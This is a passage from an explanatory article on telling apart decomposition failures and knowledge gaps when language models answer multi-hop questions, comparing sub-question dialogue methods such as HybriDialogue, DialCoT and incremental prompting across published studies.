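# Turning multi-hop questions into step-by-step dialogues to tell decomposition failures from knowledge gaps

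## Multi-hop questions, their sub-questions and the ways a model can fail

A multi-hop question requires chaining two or more facts to reach the answer. For example, answering "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" requires knowing that John Lennon performed the song and that his spouse was Yoko Ono. Each fact is one hop. Lennon links the two facts but is not named in the question, and researchers call such an unnamed link the bridge entity.

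Large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can get such questions wrong for different reasons. A model may never have learned who performed Imagine, or it may have learned both facts but fail to combine them. More factual training would help in the first case but probably do little in the second, so it is useful to know which one occurred. One way to find out is to ask for the two facts separately, one per turn of a dialogue, and compare those answers with the model's answer to the whole question. This comparison is simple to run but harder to interpret.

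The Imagine example comes from Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, who built 82,020 two-hop queries from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They write a fact as a triplet of an entity, a relation and another entity, so that the example consists of (Imagine, performer, John Lennon) and (John Lennon, spouse, Yoko Ono). In general the two facts are (e1, r1, e2) and (e2, r2, e3), where e1 is the source entity, e2 the bridge entity and e3 the target. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, treat each relation as a function, with r1(e1) = e2 and r2(e2) = e3. The whole question then asks for a composition:

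r2(r1(e1)) = e3

A longer chain adds one relation and one bridge entity for every further hop.

The sub-questions of the example are "Who is the performer of Imagine?" and "Who is the spouse of John Lennon?". The second question already names the bridge entity, John Lennon, so a model can answer it without knowing who performed Imagine. The tester can instead insert the model's own answer to the first question. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this in one of its set-ups. An early mistake then carries forward. A model that credits Imagine to Paul McCartney is then asked who McCartney's spouse is, and even a correct reply to that question leads to the wrong final answer.

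### Closed-book answering, latent answering and chain of thought

In closed-book answering, the model has no documents or search and relies on what it learned in training. Tests for missing knowledge usually work this way because a document in the prompt could supply a fact the model doesn't know.

In latent answering, the model answers without writing intermediate steps. It has to get from Imagine to Yoko Ono without writing "John Lennon", so any linking of the two facts happens inside the network.

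With chain of thought, the model writes its intermediate steps before the answer. Once it has written "John Lennon performed Imagine", it can use the name from its own text, and the remaining question is close to a single-hop one. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) use "thinking" for both prompted chains of thought and the dedicated thought tokens that newer models generate before they reply. A short reply from one of these newer models doesn't prove that it answered latently, because it may have worked through the intermediate steps in its thought tokens.

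### Four possible outcomes

A tester can ask a model the whole question and, separately, every sub-question. There are then four possible cases, depending on whether the model gets the whole question right and whether it gets all the sub-questions right.

| | Every sub-question right | At least one sub-question wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Whole question right** | Success | Shortcut or luck |
| **Whole question wrong** | Decomposition failure | Knowledge gap |

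The answers in each cell suggest its label but don't prove it. Even a success may come from a shortcut, if the model has seen "Imagine" and "Yoko Ono" together often enough in training.

The odd cell is at the top right, where a model gets the whole question right but a part of it wrong. Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer...*, generated sub-questions for HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions. Several of the best systems of the time failed a large portion of the sub-questions belonging to questions they had answered correctly. Shortcuts or guessing may not always be the reason. Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026), in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, supplied the model with two documents, often in different languages, and removed every question that the models under test could answer with a document missing. Of the multilingual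 cases in which Gemma 3 still answered a Chinese question correctly, it failed only the first sub-question in 33%. Yet the document containing the bridge entity contributed at least a third of the measured influence on the answer, and performance dropped sharply when the researchers added distracting documents on similar topics. The model seems to have used the bridging information without being able to state it on request. The experiment does not show whether this also happens in closed-book answering. Some classifications have no place for this cell. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), for example, sorts questions into correct, incorrect and missing, and a right answer with a wrong part fits none of the three.

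A wrong sub-answer shows only that the model could not produce the fact under the test conditions, which is all "knowledge gap" means here. The model may still have stored the fact. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could reproduce it when given the text that originally preceded it, and as known only if the model could also answer questions about it in different wordings and in both directions. For example, a model may be able to say that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, but not which band played its first gig there. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without thinking.

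A model that does not know who performed "Imagine" might also be bad at combining facts, but the missing fact is enough to make it fail the question, so its ability to combine facts is never tested. Some questions classified as knowledge gaps would presumably be decomposition failures if the model knew the missing facts.

The tester can also make the opposite mistake and record shaky knowledge as a decomposition failure, because one correct sub-answer may be a fluke. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, guard against this by requiring the model to answer each sub-question correctly on its own and to give the right fact consistently across several paraphrases. On their questions about dates and the order of events, the paraphrase requirement removed 15–44% of the cases that passed the sub-question requirement. The measured failure rate fell by 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points,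 depending on the model. Testing sub-questions alone therefore overstates decomposition failure, but by much too little to account for all the measured failures.

### What "decomposition failure" covers

The model may know both facts, reliably answering "John Lennon" and "Yoko Ono" to the sub-questions, and still get the whole question wrong. This failure has at least three possible causes, and the table puts them all in the same cell.

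The model may have planned the wrong sub-questions. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) defines planning as deciding what steps to take and in what order, and execution as carrying them out. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (Yadav, Nalawade et al., 2025) catalogues how six models' written reasoning departs from the right steps, using 1,080 responses to multi-hop questions with documents supplied. Some responses stopped a hop early, which in the Imagine example would mean answering "John Lennon". Others had the right number of hops but went through a wrong entity or relation, such as the song's producer instead of its performer, and some misread the question from the start. Unnecessary extra hops were the most persistent error across models and datasets. A sub-question test cannot catch any of these errors directly, because the person who writes the sub-questions has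 already done the planning. A tester can instead give the model a gold decomposition, a list of sub-questions that people have checked, and see whether its answer to the whole question improves.

A model may also fail to combine facts it has not written down. Biran and colleagues looked for the cause in the network's layers, the successive stages through which it processes a text. In their models, the bridge entity tends to emerge in the early layers and the final answer in later ones. If Lennon emerges too late, the remaining layers may no longer hold the fact about his spouse. To check this, they took an internal state from a later layer, inserted it at an earlier one and let the computation continue from there. For up to 66% of the questions a model had got wrong, at least one such insertion produced the right answer. That is an upper bound on what the method could repair, since it relies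 on picking the best pair of layers for each question.

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reproduced the failure with full control over the model's training data. They trained a small eight-layer network from scratch on invented facts, together with two-hop questions built from only some of those facts. The network learned to answer new two-hop questions as long as the second fact had featured in the two-hop training questions. If the second fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance however long training went on, even though the network had learned the fact. Their explanation is that the lower layers already find the answer to a single-fact question, so the upper layers learn only to pass it to the output and never learn to look up that fact themselves, as a two-hop question requires. When the researchers ran the computation through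 the same set of layers twice, so that those layers handled both look-ups, the network generalised to all the kinds of two-hop question it had previously failed.

This agrees fairly well with the account in *Hopping Too Late* that the knowledge is present, but not where the second hop needs it. That account may be incomplete for longer chains, since Liu and colleagues found that with more hops the final answer often becomes detectable inside the model before the bridge entity does.

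Writing the steps down avoids that problem, but a model can still lose an answer between steps. It might correctly write that Lennon performed Imagine and then, a few lines later, look up the spouse of another musician it has mentioned. The best measurements of this come from arithmetic. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave models complete procedures of 5 to 95 simple calculations, in which later steps reuse earlier results. They located the first error in each response from the ten models that usually showed their work. Calculation mistakes were the most common, but the share of first errors that came from using the wrong earlier value, swapping two values or skipping a step rose from 22.5% to 36.3% as the procedures grew longer.

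Sinha and colleagues made the task easier still. They gave models a dictionary that pairs words with numbers, then one word per turn, and the models only had to keep a running total. This required no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models did the first step almost perfectly, but within 15 turns even Qwen3-32B, the best of those tested without written reasoning, had an error-free total in fewer than half its runs. A two-hop question gives a model far fewer chances to lose track, so this kind of failure probably matters mainly for longer chains.

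Allowing chain of thought helps tell the three kinds of failure apart, but only partly. When Yu and colleagues allowed it, the models correctly answered 70–75% of the questions they had failed despite passing both conditions, which suggests that many of these failures came from having to answer without written steps. But writing out the reasoning can help a model plan better as well as combine better, so the improvement does not show which of the two had been missing.

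### The compositionality gap

The usual summary figure for decomposition failure is the compositionality gap. Let a be the number of successes and b the number of decomposition failures. Then:

compositionality gap = b / (a + b)

In words, the gap is the share of questions a model gets wrong among those whose sub-questions it answers correctly. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) credits Press and colleagues with documenting it in 2022 in the GPT-3 family of models, using two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic knowledge. Khandelwal and Pavlick define the gap in their text as the proportion of examples for which a model gets both hops right and the composition wrong, which read literally is a share of all examples. But they plot it as a share of only those examples for which the model can solve every hop, and the formula above does the same.

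The choice matters a good deal. Here are invented results for two models on the same 100 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Success (a) | 40 | 10 |
| Decomposition failure (b) | 20 | 10 |
| Knowledge gap (c) | 30 | 75 |
| Shortcut or luck (d) | 10 | 5 |
| b as a share of all 100 questions | 20% | 10% |
| b as a share of questions with every sub-question right, b / (a + b) | 33% | 50% |
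| b as a share of wrong answers to the whole question, b / (b + c) | 40% | 12% |

Among the questions where each model has the facts it needs, Model B fails to combine them half the time and Model A a third of the time. As a share of all questions, B's failure rate is half of A's, because B seldom has two facts to combine. A model with no facts would have a failure rate of zero on this measure. The last row uses the denominator of Meng and colleagues, who report decomposition failures as a share of all wrongly answered whole questions. This is a sensible way to measure how much these failures contribute to a model's errors, but it also varies with how many facts the model has. For latent answering, Yang and colleagues take steps to exclude shortcuts and then report the complement of the gap, a / (a + b), which they call latent composability. For Model A it would be 67%.

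The conditional version has its own weakness, because its denominator can become very small. Model B's 50% is based on twenty questions. Yu and colleagues found an extreme case with three base models, which had been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. Fewer than five questions at any chain length passed the paraphrase condition, too few to judge how well those models combine facts.

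## How a question is turned into a dialogue: HybriDialogue and DialCoT

In a sub-question dialogue, each turn asks for one hop of a multi-hop question. The conversion usually goes like this:

1. Find the hops by listing the facts on which the answer depends.
2. Write one sub-question for each hop.
3. Order the sub-questions so that each one comes after any other whose answer it needs.
4. Leave a placeholder wherever a sub-question needs a bridge entity.
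5. Ask the first sub-question and record the answer.
6. Write that answer into the next placeholder, ask the next sub-question, and go on to the end.

"Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" depends on two facts, so the tester splits it into "Who is the performer of Imagine?" and "Who is the spouse of [answer 1]?". The tester asks the first question, and the model answers "John Lennon". In the second turn, the tester puts that name into the placeholder and asks "Who is the spouse of John Lennon?". The model's reply, "Yoko Ono", answers the original question. If the original question had asked where the spouse was born, the tester would add a third turn to ask where Yoko Ono was born. In *From Query to Logic* (2025), a language model, rather than a tester, writes the ordered sub-questions and fills the placeholders from its earlier answers.

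Some multi-hop questions have sub-questions that don't depend on each other. "Who was born earlier, Emma Bull or Virginia Woolf?" needs two birth dates, which can be found in either order. *Multi-hop Reading Comprehension through Question Decomposition and Rescoring* (Min, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) sorted a sample of 184 multi-hop questions from HotpotQA and found that 47% went through a bridge entity, 23% asked for something that meets two separate conditions and 22% compared two things. The system in *Don't Lose Entities from Retrieval to Generation* (2026) writes the sub-questions of a comparison all at once. It writes those of other questions one at a time, because the answer to one sub-question supplies the bridge entity for the next. A comparison also needs a last turn to compare the answers, such as "Which date is earlier?"

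### A forerunner that copied the original wording

Min and colleagues also built an early automatic version of the conversion, called DecompRC. They had noticed that a sub-question is often a lightly edited stretch of the original question. For chains, their model marks where the stretch starts and ends and which word is its head. Fixed rules then turn the stretch into the first sub-question and replace it with the marker ANS in the original question to form the second. "Which team does the player named 2015 Diamond Head Classic's MVP play for?" becomes "Which player named 2015 Diamond Head Classic's MVP?" and "Which team does ANS play for?".

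The copied sub-questions have rough grammar, but they worked almost as well as ones that people had written freely. On 50 bridge questions, the system reached an F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the correct answer) of 69.4 with the copied sub-questions and 70.8 with the human-written ones. The part that copies was trained on only 400 annotated questions.

The researchers then asked people to answer the copied sub-questions without seeing the original question. Seven of the failures were caused by the decomposition, and in three of those the first sub-question had several right answers. For example, one original question was which animal races for a national title as part of a certain kind of college football game. The first sub-question was only to name a game of that kind, and there were several. A model that picked the wrong one would appear to have a knowledge gap, when the problem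 was actually the sub-question. The same could happen with the Imagine example, because other artists have also recorded the song.

### HybriDialogue: crowd workers write both sides

In *HYBRIDIALOGUE*, Nakamura, Levy and colleagues (2022) hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, to turn multi-hop questions into conversations. The questions came from OTT-QA, a set of about 45,000 multi-hop questions over text and tables, which the researchers considered too complex and artificial to reflect what real users ask. They wanted data for dialogue systems that draw on both the text and the tables of Wikipedia, not a way to diagnose failures.

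Each worker played both a seeker and an expert. The seeker wants the answer to the original multi-hop question, called the "ultimate question", but has to break it into simple questions, which the expert answers from a database. The researchers preferred one worker to two because a second person might steer the conversation away from the final answer. They asked for four to six turns and encouraged wording that depends on earlier turns, such as pronouns. For every turn, the worker wrote a question and an answer and selected the evidence, which could be a paragraph, a whole table, one or more rows, or a single cell. A conversation took about five minutes and paid $1.10 on average.

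The researchers accepted a conversation automatically if it contained OTT-QA's answer and reviewed the rest themselves. They ended up with 4,844 dialogues and 21,070 turns. These turns do not match hops one to one. In the most common pattern, the evidence runs from a page's introduction to a table, then to a row, then to a paragraph linked from the table. Some turns only lead to the right table, for instance by asking for a list of someone's accomplishments, so a model could fail one of these and still know every fact in the chain.

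Nakamura and colleagues tested simple systems on three tasks. The first was to find the introduction or table that answers the opening question. A keyword search scored 0.427 on mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 if the right item ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second, and so on. The second task was to pick the evidence for each later turn. TaPas, a model built for tables, scored 0.689 overall, 0.782 on single rows and 0.384 on single cells.

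The third task was to write the expert's reply. Given only the conversation, DialoGPT, a small dialogue model, scored 14.7 on SacreBLEU, which measures overlap with the human reply. It scored 21.6 when the evidence was added. Human raters found the replies written with the evidence more informative but less fluent and less coherent. Some replies contradicted the evidence. For example, the model gave 1998 as the year of an event that took place in 2005 according to the text.

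None of these tasks requires a model to answer the ultimate question in one step, so their results cannot separate decomposition failures from knowledge gaps. A tester could use the dialogues to separate them by also asking the model the ultimate question directly and comparing that answer with its answers in the dialogue.

### DialCoT: the model talks to itself

In *DialCoT Meets PPO*, Han, Du and colleagues (2023) had the model itself turn the question into a dialogue. Chain of thought had helped very large models, but it did little for models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) and sometimes made their performance worse. The researchers hoped that a series of simpler questions would suit small models better. Under different instructions, the same model acts as the Decomposer, which writes sub-questions, and the Solver, which answers them.

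DialCoT tests three forms of the dialogue. In DialCoT-A, the Decomposer writes all the sub-questions at once, and the Solver answers them all together. In DialCoT-M, the Decomposer also writes the full list first, but the Solver answers one sub-question at a time, with its earlier answers as context. In DialCoT-S, the two roles alternate, so the Decomposer can use each answer when it writes the next sub-question.

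DialCoT-S-PPO adds reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. At each step, the model produces its three most probable outputs, and a small separate network chooses one. The network receives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0.3 for a correct answer to a sub-question. The training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), limits how much each update can gain from making a choice more or less likely. The language model stays fixed at this stage, so the network learns only to choose better sequences from the outputs the model already produces.

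All the tasks were primary-school arithmetic word problems. Han and colleagues trained on 7,000 problems from GSM8K, which supplies intermediate questions and answers, and tested on GSM8K and three other datasets. The table gives the accuracy (%) of Flan-T5 with 11 billion parameters. The first row shows ordinary chain-of-thought training on the same 7,000 problems. SpecialFT is a rival method that used about 130,000 training examples with reasoning steps from larger models.

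| Method | GSM8K | MultiArith | ASDiv | SVAMP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought training | 16.1 | 51.7 | 36.5 | 39.7 | 36.0 |
| SpecialFT | 27.1 | 63.0 | 37.6 | 35.6 | 40.8 |
| DialCoT-A | 21.7 | 57.1 | 32.5 | 34.2 | 36.4 |
| DialCoT-M | 30.5 | 63.9 | 38.2 | 37.7 | 42.6 |
| DialCoT-S | 35.2 | 65.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 45.1 |
| DialCoT-S-PPO | 37.1 | 68.1 | 40.9 | 41.7 | 47.0 |

The best version beat SpecialFT by 6.2 points on average. Taking one step at a time added 8.7 points (the difference between DialCoT-A and DialCoT-S), and reinforcement learning added 1.9. In the results for this model, DialCoT-A does worse than chain-of-thought training on ASDiv and SVAMP, and DialCoT-M does worse on SVAMP, although Han and colleagues write that all three forms outperform it on the four sets.

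The dialogue format did not help without training. On GSM8K, the untrained model scored 12.7% with ordinary chain of thought and 10.9% with DialCoT-S. It scored 11.3% with Self-Ask, an earlier method in which a model asks itself follow-up questions before answering. Han and colleagues suggest that small models may struggle with the more complex instructions. If so, a small model can fail a sub-question dialogue because of the format, even when it could have answered the sub-questions.

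Unlike questions that require factual multi-hop recall, a word problem contains all the numbers needed to solve it, so a wrong intermediate answer usually means that the model misread or miscalculated something. On problems with three sub-questions, DialCoT-S got 60.7% of the first, 48.8% of the second and 43.8% of the last ones right, but these figures do not separate badly chosen sub-questions from bad arithmetic.

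### Design choices that decide what a dialogue measures

HybriDialogue and DialCoT both show the model its earlier turns, but they differ in who writes the sub-questions and whose answers go into the history. The table compares them with DecompRC and with a 2020 test by Tang and colleagues. That test used DecompRC's method to produce the sub-questions but filled in the correct bridge entity.

| | Who writes the sub-questions | Whose answer the next turn carries | Earlier turns visible |
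|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | A separate trained model | The system's own | No |
| Tang and colleagues | A separate trained model | The correct one | No |
| Nakamura and colleagues (reply task) | A person | The correct one | Yes |
| Han and colleagues | The tested model | Its own | Yes |

#### Who writes the sub-questions

When a person writes the sub-questions, the test reveals gaps in the model's knowledge but not failures in its planning. Madhwal and colleagues take this approach, running gold decompositions as separate calls to the model.

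A stronger model can write the dialogues more cheaply. For *KnowMT-Bench* (2025), a language model expanded single questions into sequences of two or three questions, which people reviewed and revised. In *CMT-RAG* (2026), a language model built about 9,000 dialogues from the reasoning steps of MuSiQue, another set of multi-hop questions. These dialogues average more than two sub-questions per turn, so a single turn can be a multi-hop question.

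The writing model may also reveal answers. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) used a language model to make sharded dialogues, where each turn gives a clue instead of asking a sub-question, and the model sometimes leaked an intermediate answer into a clue. In a sub-question dialogue, a first turn such as "Which former Beatle performed Imagine?" would leave only four candidates and could hide a knowledge gap.

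If the tested model writes its own sub-questions, as in DialCoT, readers can see a bad plan in those sub-questions. The score alone does not show whether a wrong final answer came from the plan or from a missing fact.

#### Own or correct bridge answers

If the tester fills the placeholder with the correct bridge entity, a model that got the performer of Imagine wrong is still asked about Lennon's spouse, so the tester learns whether it knows each fact. If the placeholder is filled with the model's own wrong answer, the second question is about the wrong person, and a tester who marks the reply against "Yoko Ono" would count two knowledge gaps where there may be only one.

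However, supplying the correct earlier answers hides how errors spread. In the system *GRASP* (2026) describes, later steps cannot revise a wrong intermediate answer. If a model gets each hop right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete a three-hop chain of its own answers correctly about 73% of the time (0.9³). A test that supplies the correct bridge entities would still show 90% accuracy at every hop. This effect appears only in hops that depend on earlier answers, so *Omanic* (2026) excludes other hops from its error rates for chained answers.

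*Ditch the Gold Standard* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2021) tested four systems that answered questions about a passage over several turns. When the history contained a system's own earlier answers instead of the correct ones, its F1 score fell by 6.5 to 15.3 points. GraphFlow, which had beaten a simpler system based on BERT, an early language model, now scored below it. This new ranking matched the judgment of people who had talked to both systems.

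The systems' mistakes only partly explain the lower scores. In 100 of the conversations, 23% of the prewritten questions became invalid when they followed the best system's own answers, most often because it was no longer clear what a pronoun or description referred to. HybriDialogue's pronouns can cause the same problem. If a model fails to name the performer, "Who is his spouse?" has no clear meaning, and a wrong reply doesn't show whether the model knows whom Lennon married. Filling a placeholder with the correct name avoids this.

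#### Whether earlier turns stay visible

In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) had a model write its own sub-questions and answer them either in one continuous text or each in a fresh context that left out the original question. Average accuracy on four multiple-choice sets was 85.6% in one context and 81.8% in separate ones. On yes/no questions from HotpotQA, it was 86.7% and 83.0%, respectively.

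One likely reason is that the original question contains hints. A model that can't reliably identify the performer can still rule out bands if its context includes the whole Imagine question, because a band has no spouse. Separate contexts remove such hints, exposing knowledge gaps that a shared context can hide. They also gave some protection against misleading hints. Adding material that biased the model's answers lowered accuracy by 3.6 points with separate contexts and by 16.0 points with a shared one. But the model sometimes wrote sub-questions that made no sense on their own, which may have caused some of the errors in separate contexts.

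Keeping earlier turns visible can also cause errors. Sinha and colleagues edited the history in their running-total task so that it contained a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and larger models were affected too. The Qwen3 models stayed stable when they could think before answering, even if every earlier answer was wrong. The effect is probably smaller in a two-hop dialogue, which is much shorter, but earlier turns can cause errors in fewer than a hundred turns. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, describe a real chat in which a model reused a setting from one piece of code in a later one, where it caused a bug.

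Deleting the model's earlier replies can fix some failures but cause others. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, replaced earlier replies in sharded dialogues with the word "Acknowledged" and had the models write the last reply again. Of 595 failures on tasks with a right or wrong answer, 50.9% became successes, but 14.7% of 1,329 successes became failures. The change helped most on function-calling tasks and hurt on programming tasks.

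A sub-question dialogue can avoid much of this risk if each question names its bridge entity. For example, "Who is the spouse of John Lennon?" doesn't depend on the earlier turn the way "Who is his spouse?" does, so the tester can ask it with and without the history. If a model reliably answers "Yoko Ono" only without the history, it has the fact, and its failure in the dialogue is not a knowledge gap.

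## Asking the sub-questions one at a time: nine models on six question sets

Madhwal and colleagues gave nine models 1,433 multi-hop questions to answer closed-book. They asked each question in three ways, which they call Direct, Assistive and Incremental.

### Three ways to ask the same question

With Direct prompting, the model gets the whole question and replies with the answer on a single line. The prompt tells it to guess if unsure and not to show reasoning.

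With Assistive prompting, the model gets all the sub-questions at once and answers them in one reply. Unlike the Direct prompt, the Assistive prompt also includes a few worked examples from the same question set.

Incremental prompting gives the model one sub-question per call, without the original question or the other sub-questions. The model's earlier answers fill the placeholders in later sub-questions. In a final call, the model receives all the sub-questions with its answers and is asked to answer the original question from these alone. Apart from that final call, this is a sub-question dialogue in which the model never sees the earlier turns.

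The researchers wrote the gold decompositions in a small programming notation. Slightly simplified, the one for "Which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital city?" looks like this:

```
answer_1: list = Which countries were the founding members of the European Union?
answer_2: list = What is the capital city of {answer_1}?
answer_3: text = Which is the northernmost city among {answer_2}?
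```

Each line names an answer, states its type and gives the sub-question, with any placeholder in curly brackets. The type keeps each answer in a form that fits into the next line.

Even a checked decomposition can differ slightly from its question. Taken literally, this example ends with a city, Berlin, although the question asks for a country. The last call of Incremental prompting could turn Berlin into Germany, but an Assistive reply stops at the third line.

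Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the nine models tested, drafted the decompositions. If a question set included reasoning steps, the model translated them into the notation; otherwise, it worked from the question alone. The researchers then checked every decomposition by hand. They dropped 55 of the original 1,488 questions, mostly because the wording was unclear, the answer depended on the current date or the decomposition was faulty. That left questions from six existing sets: 298 from Mintaka, 293 from FRAMES, 282 from MuSiQue, 274 from HotpotQA, 163 from CRAG and 123 from Bamboogle.

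Assistive and Incremental prompting give the model a fixed plan, so a wrong answer under either must come from a missing fact or a mishandled step, not from bad planning. Direct prompting leaves the planning to the model, so an improvement over Direct may come from the supplied plan, from working one step at a time, or from both.

### Large gains for smaller models, none for the strongest

The table gives accuracy in percent. The columns for all six sets pool the published figures so that every question counts equally.

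| Model | All sets, Direct | All sets, Assistive | All sets, Incremental | Bamboogle, Direct | Bamboogle, Incremental | MuSiQue, Direct | MuSiQue, Incremental |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 22 | 31 | 27 | 15.6 | 36.6 | 12.8 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 17 | 26 | 24 | 12.2 | 32.8 | 11.7 | 15.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 | 31 | 33 | 21.3 | 48.0 | 9.2 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 25 | 35 | 33 | 18.7 | 43.9 | 16.0 | 19.9 |
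| Qwen2.5 72B | 32 | 42 | 43 | 31.7 | 61.0 | 23.0 | 26.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40 | 50 | 50 | 45.5 | 68.3 | 24.5 | 31.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63 | 61 | 60 | 83.7 | 80.5 | 37.2 | 35.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69 | 70 | 66 | 85.4 | 86.9 | 47.5 | 45.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 72 | 72 | 68 | 84.6 | 87.0 | 53.9 | 46.1 |

The six smaller models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, all did better with the sub-questions. Assistive prompting raised their scores by 9 to 11 points, and Incremental prompting raised them by 4 to 13. The three frontier models gained almost nothing from Assistive prompting (Gemini 2.5 Flash lost a little) and lost 3 to 4 points with Incremental prompting.

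The gains also depend heavily on the question set. On Bamboogle, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy rose from 45.5% to 68.3% under Incremental prompting, and the other five small and mid-sized models gained at least 20 points each. On HotpotQA, the same six models' accuracy changed by between −5.3 and +2.2 points. Sub-questions help little if a model lacks the facts, or if it was already using a shortcut to reach its right answers. The accuracy figures don't show which of these applies to HotpotQA.

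### What a gain is made of

Llama's 22.8-point rise on Bamboogle is a net change, because some answers went from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. Madhwal and colleagues also report how often the Direct and Incremental answers agree, and what share of the correct Direct answers come from questions where the two agree. We can use these figures to estimate how many answers changed in each direction.

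| Direct answer compared with Incremental answer | Llama 3.3 70B, Bamboogle | Llama 3.3 70B, MuSiQue | GPT-5.1, MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right both ways | 51 | 41 | 116 |
| Rescued (wrong, then right) | 33 | 47 | 14 |
| Newly broken (right, then wrong) | 5 | 28 | 36 |
| Wrong both ways, different answers | 23 | 127 | 64 |
| Wrong both ways, same answer | 11 | 39 | 52 |
| Questions | 123 | 282 | 282 |

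These counts are approximate because they assume that two answers with the same meaning are both right or both wrong, while in the study a language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash again) judged correctness and agreement separately. A second calculation, from the study's error-detection results, gives counts within about two of these.

On MuSiQue, asking the sub-questions one at a time raised Llama's score by 19 questions, or 6.7 points. This is the net of 47 questions that went from wrong to right and 28 that went from right to wrong. The 47 are the candidates for decomposition failure, so using the 6.7-point rise as the rate of decomposition failure would miss more than half of them.

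The rescued questions are the best candidates because the model got from its own sub-answers to the right final answer. If we assume that a correct Incremental answer means the model got every sub-question right, we can apply the compositionality gap formula to the table. Llama's gap is then 33 / (51 + 33), or 39%, on Bamboogle and 53% on MuSiQue. GPT-5.1's gap on MuSiQue is 11%. The assumption is imperfect, since a chain with a wrong step can still end at the right answer. The study can't identify these cases because it marks only final answers.

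Some rescues have little to do with decomposition. One Bamboogle question is when the first location of the world's largest coffeehouse chain opened. GPT-5.1 answered 31 March 1971 under Direct prompting and 30 March, the accepted date, under Assistive. This counts as a rescue because the judge required exact dates, but the model almost certainly identified Starbucks both times and got only the day wrong under Direct.

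A more convincing example is a FRAMES question that asks how many more career home runs one baseball player hit than another, describing both players without naming them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's Direct answer was 142. With the sub-questions, the model identified Willie Mays (660) and Jackie Robinson (141) and subtracted correctly to get 519.

Madhwal and colleagues suspect that when a model answers a question correctly but fails when given the sub-questions, its original answer was often a shortcut. In their explanation, the model knew the final answer but not an intermediate fact, which the sub-questions exposed. One of their examples fits this explanation poorly. Asked directly, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly gave 5 August 1948 as the birth date of the artist who painted the cover of *The Savage Frontier*. Given the sub-questions, it named the wrong artist and gave that man's birth date. A model is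 unlikely to guess an exact date or to have learned it in connection with the book's title. It more probably recalled the right artist on one attempt and not on the other.

Assistive prompting may also help by giving the model more text to write before the final answer. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Thinking to Recall* on SimpleQA-Verified, where 90% of the questions need only one hop. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% with no reasoning. Writing down related facts helped further. Reasoning did not help more on the questions labelled as complex, although there were few of those. So a model can improve under Assistive prompting because it recalls single facts better.

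That is less likely under Incremental prompting, at least for a model that doesn't generate reasoning before its reply, because each call requires only a few words of output. Llama 3.3 70B reached the same overall accuracy with both methods, which suggests that the extra text was not essential to its gain.

Smaller models might also have improved if they had written out their own steps, but the study did not test this. Meng and colleagues compared sub-question prompting with ordinary chain of thought on two-hop questions with documents supplied. Sub-question prompting clearly did better, even on questions the model had failed despite answering their parts correctly. At least in that setting, a good plan helps more than writing out steps alone.

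#### What the remaining errors mean

Madhwal and colleagues classify a question as a knowledge gap if the model fails it under both Direct and Assistive prompting. This is looser than the definition based on sub-answers, because a model that knows every fact can still fail both ways by repeatedly mishandling a step. They put knowledge gaps by this definition at about 67% for both GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

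The paper describes the 67% once as a share of disagreements between the two methods and once as a share of failures. Only the second description fits its other figures. On Mintaka, GPT-5.1's cases divide into 17.0% rescued, 14.9% newly broken and 68.1% wrong both ways. Those percentages require at least 47 questions, but the model's Direct and Assistive answers disagreed on only about 19. The total must therefore include questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer twice. Among true disagreements, GPT-5.1 got roughly 40% wrong both ways.

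A model may still store a fact that it repeatedly fails to give, although Madhwal and colleagues attribute these errors to "a fundamental lack of parametric knowledge" (facts stored in the model itself). Calderon and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, a slightly later model, on single facts. More than 70% of its errors concerned facts that it could reproduce in their original context. Thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that thinking models stored but could not recall directly. A gold decomposition can't supply the rest, because it contains no answers.

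### How errors compound over the hops

Under Incremental prompting, a model that answers each hop correctly with probability p, and whose errors are independent, completes a chain of t hops with probability pᵗ. At 90% per hop, this gives 73% for three hops, as noted earlier, and 66% for four.

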